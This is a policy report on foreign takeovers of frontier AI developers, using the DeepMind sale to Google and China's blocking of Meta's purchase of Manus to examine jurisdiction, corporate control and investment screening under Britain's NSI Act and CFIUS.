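# Foreign acquisition of frontier AI developers and the limits of national oversight

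## Ownership, control and jurisdiction over an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, or ones close to them. When a foreign company buys one, control over how it builds, tests and releases its models can pass to another country. Investment screening lets a government review such purchases on security grounds and allow them, attach conditions or forbid them. How effective screening is depends first on where the parts of the company are and who controls them.

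In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company known for deep reinforcement learning, a method of training software by trial and error, for about £400 million. The British government issued no formal statement. The AI Now Institute, a US research institute, found one mention of DeepMind in that year's parliamentary record, in a House of Lords debate on research several months after the sale. Competition authorities did not review the deal either, according to the forum post *Should we break up Google DeepMind?*, because DeepMind's revenue was below their thresholds. Britain now screens foreign purchases under an Act from 2021.

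China took the opposite course, on what looked like a weaker claim. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought Manus in December 2025 for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself, so it is a borderline case under the definition above. The company began in China, but by the time of the sale its headquarters and most of its staff were in Singapore. China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which houses the office that reviews foreign investment for security, nonetheless told the parties on 27 April 2026 to withdraw from the deal. Crellin (2026) reported in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* that the order was one line long. By August Manus was returning to independent operation, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*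 (2026).

### The parts of a developer

A developer is a legal entity, registered in a particular country, that uses staff, computing power, data and money to produce model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Each of these can be in a different country, and some are much easier to move than others. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and a copy can be sent abroad as quickly as any other file. People move more slowly and take with them know-how that isn't recorded in any file. Data centres can hardly be moved, though a developer can rent space in one abroad. The legal seat is the easiest to move, since a company can transfer it to another country, known as redomiciling, without relocating its engineers.

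Before Meta moved to acquire it, Manus had spread its legal entities, staff and investors across several countries. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, reconstructs the history. Engineers at a Beijing company founded in April 2022 developed the early version of the product. A Singapore company set up around 2023 became its published developer. Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million funding round in spring 2025 and took a board seat. The headquarters and core team moved to Singapore that summer, and by December the company had 105 employees across Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. Manus may also have had a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which the Chinese state magazine China Today (2026) describes. The magazine gives the Beijing company a different name than Chambers does, so the list of legal entities remains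 uncertain.

Computing power adds a complication, because foreign companies often run data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent of the total by investment value, which the study uses as a stand-in for computing capacity. The 48 per cent figure is rough, because the study could not identify an operator for projects worth 36 per cent of the total. Even so, a developer can train its models in its own country on machines run by a foreign company. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act also distinguishes location from ownership. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, the Act sets four tiers that require differing degrees of European ownership as well as European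 location.

Many countries lack the computing hardware that AI developers need. According to an Oxford count reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 33 countries had cloud data centres with AI chips, and only 24 of them had facilities suited to training models. A shortage of computing power can lead a developer to sell. DeepMind gave access to computing power as one of its reasons for joining Google.

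### The grounds on which a state can claim authority

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to give orders to a person or company and enforce them. Richardson and colleagues set out two relevant principles of international law. The territorial principle lets a state regulate conduct that occurs within its borders or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets it regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad.

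A state may claim jurisdiction over an AI developer on the basis of staff, offices and computers in the state's territory, the company's registration under its law, or the citizenship of the founders and engineers. Governments have also relied on sales, ownership and the origin of a technology, and each of these three has been decisive in a large case.

In 2001, the European Commission blocked General Electric's merger with Honeywell, although both companies were American and the US Justice Department was ready to allow the merger with limited divestitures. According to Chambers, the Commission had jurisdiction because the companies' combined turnover exceeded €5 billion worldwide and each had turnover of more than €250 million within the European Community. The merger agreement made European approval a condition of closing, so the Commission's refusal ended the deal everywhere. The Commission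 was applying competition law, which concerns market power rather than security, but the same reasoning would still give any large market some claim to jurisdiction over a developer whose models its residents buy.

The United States objected to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, because Beijing could coerce it, even though TikTok's American users, data and offices were within US territory throughout. ByteDance has important operations in China. In 2017 one of its subsidiaries bought the US app Musical.ly, which became part of TikTok's American business. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases in the country, reviewed the deal after it was completed, and in August 2020 ByteDance was ordered to divest. A joint venture formed in early 2026 left ByteDance with less than 20 per cent.

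The origin of the technology is the least settled ground for jurisdiction. According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), a law firm's note, the NDRC considered where Manus's technology was developed, where its engineers had gained their expertise and how the intellectual property had left the original Chinese company. The order gives no reasons, so this is inference, and Chambers calls its own account a reconstruction. The inference rests largely on the order's use of the word "project" for Manus, without naming a company. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), another law firm's note, also takes this wording as a sign that China was looking past the formal corporate structure. On Chambers' reading, the ground is in effect territorial, because work done in China years earlier ties a later sale in Singapore to Chinese law, which covers "indirect" as well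 as direct foreign investment. Nobody can say in advance how much past work would be enough.

Singapore had a stronger territorial claim than China but did not press it. In July 2026, its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that China's order blocking the Meta-Manus deal broke no Singaporean law. He added that a technology company's home country decides whether it may relocate, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

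The host state is the country where the developer's staff, offices and computers are, and the buyer's state is the country whose law governs the acquiring company. The table covers the simplest sale, in which a foreign company buys all the shares of a developer whose staff, computers and owners were all in one country before the sale.

| Ground | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Host state | Host state, until the buyer moves staff or computers |
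| Place of incorporation | Host state | Host state for the developer; buyer's state for its new parent |
| Nationality of people | Host state, and the home states of any foreign staff | The same |
| Origin of the technology | Host state | Host state for existing work; for later work, the country where it takes place |
| Sales in a market | Every state with customers | The same |
| Ownership | Host state | Buyer's state |

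Only ownership passes outright on the day of the sale. The new owner can then move the staff, the computers and the new research abroad, and each move weakens another of the host state's claims. Manus did not fit this simple pattern, because a third country stopped the deal. Singapore was the host state and the United States was the buyer's state.

Several states may have grounds to claim jurisdiction over the same data centre. Richardson and colleagues note that whether any of them succeeds depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Jeremie Jourdan, a Brussels lawyer, told Wu, Chen and Baptista of Reuters that Manus's move to Singapore made the order harder for China to enforce, but that China could go after Meta's assets in China. Even an official with a good legal claim has to ask what the state could seize or close, and whom it could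 fine, if the company refused to comply.

### Ownership and control

Ownership means holding a company's shares. Control is the practical power to decide what the company does, and it can come from shares, board seats, contracts or money. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.208 Control*, which CFIUS applies, defines control as the power, "direct or indirect, whether or not exercised", to decide important matters. It lists ten kinds of decision, including relocating research facilities, handling secret technical information and appointing senior managers. The list doesn't mention testing a product or setting its release date, although it extends to "similarly important matters".

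The regulation's worked examples show that control depends only loosely on the size of a stake. A foreign investor with 9 per cent of a US business controls it if the investor can also veto important matters, such as the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 7 per cent has control if it has the right to terminate significant contracts. An investor with 20 per cent does not have control if it has signed an irrevocable promise to stay passive and keeps only a few standard protections for minority shareholders. A general partner with 2 per cent of a partnership and sole authority over its decisions controls it, even if two other partners hold 49 per cent each.

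Britain takes a similar approach. The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* statement, which explains when ministers expect to examine a deal, mentions loans, options and debt-to-equity swaps as ways an investor might gain influence. This matters for AI developers because they need so much outside capital.

For twelve years, DeepMind's owner, Google, was in the United States while its co-founder Demis Hassabis kept day-to-day control from London. He eventually took charge of Google's other AI work too. ThePrint's *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a Bloomberg opinion column, describes the result inside Google as a British takeover. The column reports that in August 2026 Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive, and that the new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, works from Mountain View, California. Under the American definition, control had not changed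 hands, because an unused power still counts as control. Google could have moved the top job at any time, so a host state that was reassured by having the chief executive in London was relying on Google's goodwill.

### Investment screening

Screening applies when control changes hands. The parties notify the government, or officials select the deal themselves, and the government decides whether the new owner poses a risk. Legislators designed these systems for assets that are dangerous to possess or harmful to lose. The American statute, in the U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, ties national security to homeland security and critical infrastructure. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which appeared while Congress was considering a bill to extend review to emerging technology, took its cases from the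 chip industry: the attempted purchases of Lattice Semiconductor and Qualcomm. Ports raise the same concern, and Malay Mail (2026) compares the Manus order with Beijing's criticism, a year earlier, of a $23 billion sale of ports to a consortium led by the American firm BlackRock. The danger with a missile factory, a harbour or a chip plant depends on who holds it and who can shut it off. A decision to cut short the testing of an AI model poses a different kind of danger, because it can harm the host state even if no engineer or file moves. The British statement limits the screening power strictly to national security, so an official worried about such a decision has to show that it is a national security matter. The official has some room to do so because the Act deliberately leaves the term undefined.

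### Two worries about foreign buyers

People debating the sale of AI developers often merge the worry that a hostile state will gain the technology with the worry that a friendly state will gain the final say over it.

The first is about copying. Once a rival has weights, designs or know-how, no later order can bring them back, and the rival does not need to own the company to get them. The UK Government statement gives the example of a university that licenses AI research for robots to a logistics company. An investment firm with a minority stake in that company comes from a country whose laws give the government access to private data. The statement treats this as a possible case for examination, although nobody is buying the university. China's order against Manus probably belongs here too, with the United States as the rival, but this cannot be confirmed from the order, which gives no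 reasons.

The second worry is about control over decisions, and it arises even if nothing leaks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department required the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The US government could do this without any takeover because Anthropic was already under its jurisdiction. The sale of a British or French developer to an American company would give it power over that developer too.

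The investor Ian Hogarth, in *AI Nationalism*, predicted in 2018 that states would start to block foreign takeovers in AI, and asked whether Britain should have kept DeepMind independent. A 2023 count cited by the AI Now Institute put Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers at 7.2 per cent, or 1.9 per cent without DeepMind. Yet an independent DeepMind might have been a weaker company. The Bloomberg column doubts that it could have sustained its research culture alone, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that just two countries control about 90 per cent of frontier computing power. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief from the University of Cambridge's ai@cam, accepts that full self-sufficiency is out of reach for Britain and asks which dependencies the country can accept. Whether DeepMind would have been weaker without the 2014 sale cannot be known, but the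 possibility is a stronger argument against blocking such a sale than against attaching terms to it.

Investment screening is better suited to hostile buyers than to friendly ones. British ministers weigh the sensitivity of the target, the character of the acquirer and the amount of control it would gain. They judge the acquirer largely by its ties to hostile states, so a large American technology company will usually be rated a low risk on that measure. Britain still examines some American acquisitions closely. RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* reports that American-linked buyers figured in 23 per cent of the deals Britain examined in detail in 2025–26, against 30 per cent for Chinese-linked ones. The British statement also names dependency as a separate risk, giving the example of a reputable foreign operator taking over a telecoms network, where the concern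 is the country's supply. Applying the same idea to a foreign parent's decisions about when a model is safe to release would be new.

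## Working out which safety decisions move to the buyer

Before judging whether a sale is dangerous, an official has to work out which decisions the buyer would take over. Managers at an AI developer make many decisions that affect public safety. Some pass to the buyer on the day the sale closes, and others only years later, through a reorganisation that no government reviews.

### Listing the decisions

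Six decisions cover most of what a host state might worry about:

- whether to start, continue or pause the training of a new model
- when to release a model, and with what published evidence about its safety
- which outsiders may test a model, and whether they see it before release
- who guards the model weights against theft
- which military and police uses the company allows
- how much money, staff and computing power go to safety research

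For each safety decision, the official asks who makes it now, who could make it after the sale and how the power would pass. Part of the answer is in the articles of association, the shareholders' agreement and the sale contract, which show who appoints the chief executive, who approves the budget and who can veto a contract. The rest depends on practical facts. A subsidiary that trains its models on its parent's computers has to ask for time on them, even if its charter gives it complete independence.

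To avoid blaming foreign ownership for too much, an official can imagine a domestic buyer of the same size. If the decision would still have moved, the cause is the developer's loss of independence, and a review based on the buyer's nationality won't address it. The official should also ask what say the government had in the decision before the sale. Founders and investors normally make all six decisions. If the government had no power over them, it loses only the chance to gain that power later over a company wholly within its reach.

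### The terms of the 2014 sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Until the sale, they and their board made any of the six decisions that arose. The company's best-known system at the time played Atari games, and no public body anywhere tested AI models. DeepMind was already partly foreign-owned, as its early backers included Founders Fund, a San Francisco venture capital firm, and Horizons Ventures of Hong Kong.

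Reported prices range from $400 million to $650 million. *A Lost Decade?*, an essay by Davies published by the AI Now Institute, cites one newspaper report of £400 million and another of more than $500 million. Some of the difference disappears when the currencies are converted, because £400 million was worth roughly $650 million at the time.

Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind. According to a December 2023 New York Times account by Cade Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders required that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee their most advanced systems. Google accepted both conditions, whereas Facebook offered the founders more money but would not accept them.

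The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that the second promise was a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. If DeepMind ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people across most intellectual work, an ethics board would control it. On paper, the founders had secured one of the six decisions outright, the one on military use, and a claim on training and release if DeepMind built AGI.

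The promises were hard to enforce. The founders had negotiated them as owners, but after the sale they were Google's employees. The British government was not a party to the agreement, so it could not enforce it. Neither company published the terms, so nobody outside the companies could tell whether Google was keeping to them.

### The ethics board and the bid for independence

Google set up an ethics board after acquiring DeepMind. Both companies declined to reveal who sat on it, according to doc.surf's *Google DeepMind*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. In her book *Supremacy* (2024), Parmy Olson, a journalist who has covered DeepMind for years, describes a 2015 meeting at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, after which the board faded away. Musk helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor, at the end of that year.

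DeepMind opened its own ethics unit in 2017, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an adviser. The unit did research but had no power to stop projects. Suleyman had been the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, according to a book review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. He announced in December 2019 that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy job at Google.

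Meanwhile the founders were negotiating to regain some of the control they had sold. Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure of a kind nonprofit groups use. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's staff learned of this that spring. Oversight of the lab's ethics went to a committee made up mostly of senior Google executives.

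DeepMind had little to bargain with because it depended on Google's money. Its 2019 accounts show the parent group writing off about £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. A British conglomerate that had spent as much would have had the same reasons to refuse DeepMind independence, so this loss of control comes from ownership by a large company of any nationality. Independence would have left the decisions with a separate company in London, which Parliament could regulate without also having to deal with an owner in California, though ministers would still have had no vote.

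### The merger with Google Brain and the race to release

DeepMind stayed a separate entity inside Google for several years, as Davies notes. That ended in April 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain, the company's AI lab in Mountain View, California. Hassabis ran the combined unit, Google DeepMind, from London. The merger gave him authority over far more of Google's AI work. It also made his lab responsible for Gemini, Google's main family of models, so release dates became a commercial question for the whole group.

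The pressure behind this came from OpenAI. Mallaby's book, as the *Book review* summarises it, describes AI companies as fairly cautious about releasing models until late 2022, when OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT on a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. ChatGPT's popularity removed the incentive to go slowly. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". An independent British DeepMind would have faced this competition too. It could perhaps have stayed out of the race and kept to research, but Google had a search business to defend and was unlikely to let DeepMind do that.

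Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google still hadn't published one two weeks later, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. According to TIME, Google published a model card, a short document describing the model and its testing, 22 days after the release, and a fuller report about a month after the release.

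In August, 60 members of the British Parliament signed a letter of protest addressed to Hassabis in London (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They relied on commitments, quoted in PauseAI's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), that Google had signed for the whole group at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google had agreed to test models before deploying them, with independent evaluators "as appropriate", and to disclose whether governments took part. A company spokesperson told TIME that Google was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had been among the testers.

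The forum post *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* pointed out, however, that the institute had received the model only after its release. A few months earlier, the institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before they came out, though both companies are American-owned and based in San Francisco. The developer's London headquarters did not give the British testers earlier access. British law did not require any developer, whoever owned it, to have its models tested, and the lawmakers could only write a letter.

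Relations improved in December 2025, when the government and Google DeepMind announced a partnership, which Kahn (2025) describes in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*. It covers joint research with the institute on monitoring the reasoning steps that a model writes out before it answers, on the social and emotional effects of AI, and on its effects on employment. British scientists also get priority access to several of the company's research tools. The institute tests the company's models under a voluntary agreement, and Kahn asked whether it could stay objective about a partner's models. William Isaac, a director at Google DeepMind, did not answer directly, but said that the research was separate from other dealings between the two, and that both sides contributed people and resources without any payment. Either Google or the government can therefore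 reduce its contribution whenever it likes.

### Military and police work

Contracts that Google signed as the parent company have changed DeepMind's position on military work more than any decision made in the lab. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon project on drone footage, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". That year, DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, also signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. For a time, the whole group's policy matched what the founders had asked for in 2014.

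In February 2025 Google, DeepMind's American owner, dropped a safeguard by deleting the list of AI uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who heads the London lab, announced the change in a post written with James Manyika, a Google executive. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security.

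In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. One of their concerns was Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud computing and AI tools to Israel, including its military. Google's cloud business sells these services, and the researchers who build the models have no formal say over who buys them.

The dispute grew in April 2026, when Google agreed to provide AI to the Pentagon for classified work. On 1 May the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The fullest inside account is *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026) by Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned. Turner describes lobbying senior colleagues for months, including Google's chief scientist,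 Jeff Dean. He drafted a set of red lines for government contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. On his account, Google never evaluated the draft, and until the company signed, managers insisted that it wouldn't give in to the Pentagon. Hassabis then maintained that Google's AI principles "haven't changed".

Turner began his campaign by objecting to Google selling cloud services to agencies of the Department of Homeland Security after federal agents shot two people dead in January 2026. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the campaign widened when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept deals with no restriction on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, interprets the contract as permitting almost any use the US government wants. He calls it a cautionary tale, given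 the condition Hassabis had set when he sold DeepMind. Both men oppose the deal, and their reading of it is hard to check because the deal is classified.

A Google director also resigned over the contracts in June (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October, so did Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in DeepMind's London office who had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. She had stopped work the day after the Pentagon announcement, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to several more people who had resigned or were about to (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*). The resignations did not change the contract. Engineers have some influence because they are hard to replace, but they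 lose it when they leave.

Foreign ownership matters more for military use than for release decisions. A large British owner might have sold the same models to the British armed forces, or to the Pentagon. But an American company depends on the US government for contracts and is subject to its orders, so it finds a demand from the Pentagon much harder to refuse. Even so, DeepMind's founders and staff lost the most from the change. There is no sign that British ministers wanted a ban on military use, and the United States is Britain's closest military ally.

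### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He is a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

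Kavukcuoglu had joined DeepMind before the sale and started its deep learning team. He moved to Mountain View in the year before his promotion, and responsibility for Gemini went with him. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important project on AI coding, also moved there. Researchers had kept working on two continents after the 2023 merger, which slowed decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Google was months late with its next flagship model and losing senior staff to competitors. The company says London remains an important hub. Hassabis stays there, in a new office, to work on strategy.

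Accounts differ on why Hassabis stepped back. Google and Hassabis say it was his own choice, as he had been handing over daily duties for about a year and preferred science to running a business. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, also gives a less flattering version, which begins with the extra control Hassabis demanded and won after an image-generation product failed in 2024. For a host state, the motive matters less than the new reporting line. The person who makes day-to-day decisions about Gemini now works in the buyer's state and reports directly to the parent's chief executive.

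Three weeks before the announcement, Hassabis had published a proposal for a public body with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. He wanted the United States to set it up, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* compares the design to FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Hassabis was running the most important AI lab in Britain when he proposed this plan, which would put two of the six decisions, on pausing and on release, partly under American public control. He might well have made the same proposal as head of an independent company, since most of the other developers the body would have to restrain are American.

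### The completed list

The table shows where each decision was made before the sale and where it is made now. The last column compares this with a sale to a British buyer of the same size.

| Decision | Before the 2014 sale | Since August 2026 | How it moved | With a large British owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train or pause | Founders and board, within their investors' money | Kavukcuoglu, under Pichai | Google bought the shares and supplied the computers | The same |
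| Release | Founders and board | Kavukcuoglu, under Pichai | The 2023 merger gave the lab responsibility for Gemini | The same |
| Outside testing | Founders and board, with no public tester in existence | Google, by voluntary agreement | Google made commitments for the whole group | Much the same, unless Parliament legislated |
| Guarding the weights | DeepMind's own staff | Google | Training moved to Google's data centres | Custody would move, with less exposure to US law |
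| Military and police uses | Founders and board | Google | Google changed its principles and signed the contracts | The power would move, with less pressure from Washington |
| Safety research | Founders and board, within their investors' money | Google | Google sets the budget | The same |

The weights have become far more important since 2014, when a thief would have gained little from a program that played Atari games. A rival state would now pay a great deal to copy them, and whoever runs the data centres guards them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, ties stronger protection of the weights to the appearance of dangerous capabilities, but the company can change it. Google probably protects the weights better than a small London company could have, so the transfer may have been a gain for anyone worried mainly about theft by a hostile state.

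The budget for safety research is harder to judge, because Google doesn't publish how much of its computing power the work receives. The sale increased the total available and let the parent decide how to divide it. According to Nolan, Dean, who left Google in August 2026 to start a company, said that working outside a public company leaves room for choices that are not purely in the company's financial interest. That is a reason to expect a commercial owner to divide computing power differently, but it applies equally to a company listed in London.

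### Whether the sale cost Britain its say

Hassabis's twelve years running DeepMind from London are evidence against the claim. ThePrint calls the lab a "semi-autonomous republic" within its parent group. People in Britain probably had more influence over advanced AI than they would have had at a smaller, independent DeepMind.

That influence belonged to the individuals and did not pass to the British state. Google dropped its pledge on weapons, released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report and signed the Pentagon contract, all while Hassabis was chief executive in London. British lawmakers objected publicly in the Gemini case but had no means to act. The British state therefore lost less from the 2026 move to California than the reaction in London suggested. The move did make informal contact harder, since ministers and officials can no longer cross the city to meet the person who runs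 Gemini day to day.

The agreements with the AI Security Institute are better evidence that Britain kept some say, because they give officials technical access that most governments lack. But American developers with no British founder or headquarters have given the institute similar access. The access therefore seems to depend more on the institute's skill than on where DeepMind is based, and DeepMind would probably have offered it under any owner.

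The argument from capital is strong. Davies reports that Britain had 1.4 per cent of the world's computing capacity in 2023, behind Italy, Russia and Finland. Google planned to spend up to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026. Private money for new AI companies is far easier to find now than in 2014. David Silver, one of DeepMind's best-known researchers, left in 2026 and raised $1.1 billion in the first funding round for his new company, Ineffable Intelligence, according to The Straits Times. But that is about half of one per cent of Google's planned capital spending that year. To stay at the frontier, an independent DeepMind would have needed a rich backer, very likely an American one, and backers on that scale usually ask for board seats or vetoes.

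The six decisions had belonged to DeepMind's founders, not to Britain. The founders lost them mostly because they sold to a large company, and competition after ChatGPT would have put pressure on release dates under any owner. The loss that comes from foreign ownership is that a second government can now give orders to the company that controls the models. An order to Google like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could require a licence before British engineers in London used a model they had helped to build. Such rules could still have affected an independent DeepMind that rented American computers, but Washington would have had no American parent company to instruct.

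## Checking whether the law reaches the deal

An official who has worked out what a sale would transfer to the buyer still needs the legal power to review the sale. Every screening law has its own test for which companies, buyers and stakes it covers, and the result can depend on a detail such as whether a branch office is a separate company.

The example here is an invented lab, a London company with 300 staff in the city, 40 in California and 20 in Berlin. The two foreign offices are research subsidiaries. The lab's main product is a general-purpose model that reads text and images and writes code. Training the latest version took about 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and sales last year were £20 million. An American company offers £3 billion for all the shares, and a Gulf state's investment fund offers the same.

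### Britain's NSI Act

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSI Act) gives British ministers two ways to examine a deal. Buyers must notify the government of some purchases in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI, and wait for approval before closing. Ministers can also "call in" a deal in any part of the economy to examine it in detail. The Act applies to both British and foreign buyers, whatever the value of the deal, according to Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Act*. The Act therefore covers both offers for the lab.

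A buyer must notify the government when its shares or votes in a listed company rise above 25 per cent, and again when they pass 50 per cent and when they reach 75 per cent. Under a UK government regulation, a company is listed only if it carries on a listed activity in the United Kingdom. A notifiable purchase that closes without approval is void, and the buyer may face civil or criminal penalties, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions* (2023). An individual can face up to five years in prison, and a business can be fined up to 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher.

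The call-in power covers much more. The UK statute requires only that the minister "reasonably suspects" that a deal may put national security at risk. A stake below 25 per cent is enough if it brings material influence over the company's policy. Ministers can also call in purchases of assets, including information and techniques with economic value. The Act gives source code and algorithms as examples, so a sale of model weights without the company would almost certainly qualify.

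Once the government accepts a notification, it has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. A call-in starts another 30 working days of assessment, which ministers can extend by 45, or by longer if the buyer agrees. If nobody notified the deal, ministers can call it in only within six months of learning about it and within five years of its completion. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer had a duty to notify and failed to do so.

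### General-purpose models and the British list

The British list covers less of the AI industry than its heading, "Artificial intelligence", suggests. The AI schedule in the UK government's *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* regulations (2021) covers companies that research AI, or that develop or produce goods, software or technology using it, but only if they do so for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. The schedule defines AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret data in a way that approximates human thinking, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, all "with a view to achieving a specific objective".

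This wording doesn't fit developers of general-purpose models well. The London lab's model has no single objective, and its managers wouldn't describe their purpose as tracking people. Neither buyer has to notify on a narrow reading, but both do on a broader one, because the model can pick out objects in a photograph and find flaws in computer code, and one listed purpose among several is enough. A lab with a robotics team or a product for security departments would clearly be covered, but the regulations are unclear about a lab that sells only a general assistant. A cautious buyer would notify anyway, since an unnecessary notification takes a few weeks and failing to make a required one could void a £3 billion purchase.

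The UK government intends to change the schedule. It consulted on a draft between July and October 2025 and published its decisions in March 2026, in its response on the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). The draft removed companies that only use off-the-shelf AI in their internal processes. It added companies that develop AI systems where that work creates or improves AI capabilities, makes computation faster or produces technology that consumers cannot get. In some of the 25 replies on AI, respondents complained that this would still catch routine business. The government now plans to cover only companies that create or modify AI systems themselves, and to exclude those that use another company's AI under licence or make minor changes when they install it.

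The London lab would be on the new list whatever its customers did with the model, because it creates an AI system. The model's size would probably not matter, because the government's planned changes do not include the computing-power threshold that some respondents asked for. The draft also covers some companies that test AI systems. Respondents suggested limiting this to sensitive work such as safety and security testing of frontier models, and the government agreed to reconsider which kinds of testing to include. The sale of a firm that tests other developers' models could also need approval.

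These changes are not law until ministers bring secondary legislation to Parliament. The existing rules remain in force until then, according to the UK government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*. On 28 September 2026, RUSI still described the changes as subject to that legislation.

### CFIUS and the California office

CFIUS, the American screening committee, can review any transaction that could give a foreign person control of a US business. It can review the Gulf fund's offer for the London lab because of the 40 people in California, but not the American company's offer, because that buyer isn't foreign. Under the regulation in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.252 U.S. business*, the American branch or subsidiary of a foreign company counts as a US business. Sales alone would not be enough. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign company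 licenses technology to American customers and supports them remotely, but it is not a US business because it has no staff or assets in the country.

The California office employs about a ninth of the lab's staff, but an American objection could still end the whole deal. In December 2016 President Obama barred a Chinese buyer from acquiring the American business of Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment. Within days, the buyer dropped its offer for the entire company.

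CFIUS can also review stakes too small to give the investor control, if the US business works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The rule in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment* sets no minimum percentage. It applies when the investor gains access to unpublished technical information, a board or observer seat, or a say in decisions about critical technologies. If the Gulf fund bought 3 per cent of such a business and gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, CFIUS could examine the purchase. British ministers could review the same stake only if it gave the fund material influence.

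eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* defines critical technologies in American law by referring to other lists, mostly from export control. Those lists cover weapons, nuclear and biological materials, and certain entries on the Commerce Department's control list. The definition does not name AI, so an AI model counts as a critical technology only if one of those lists includes it.

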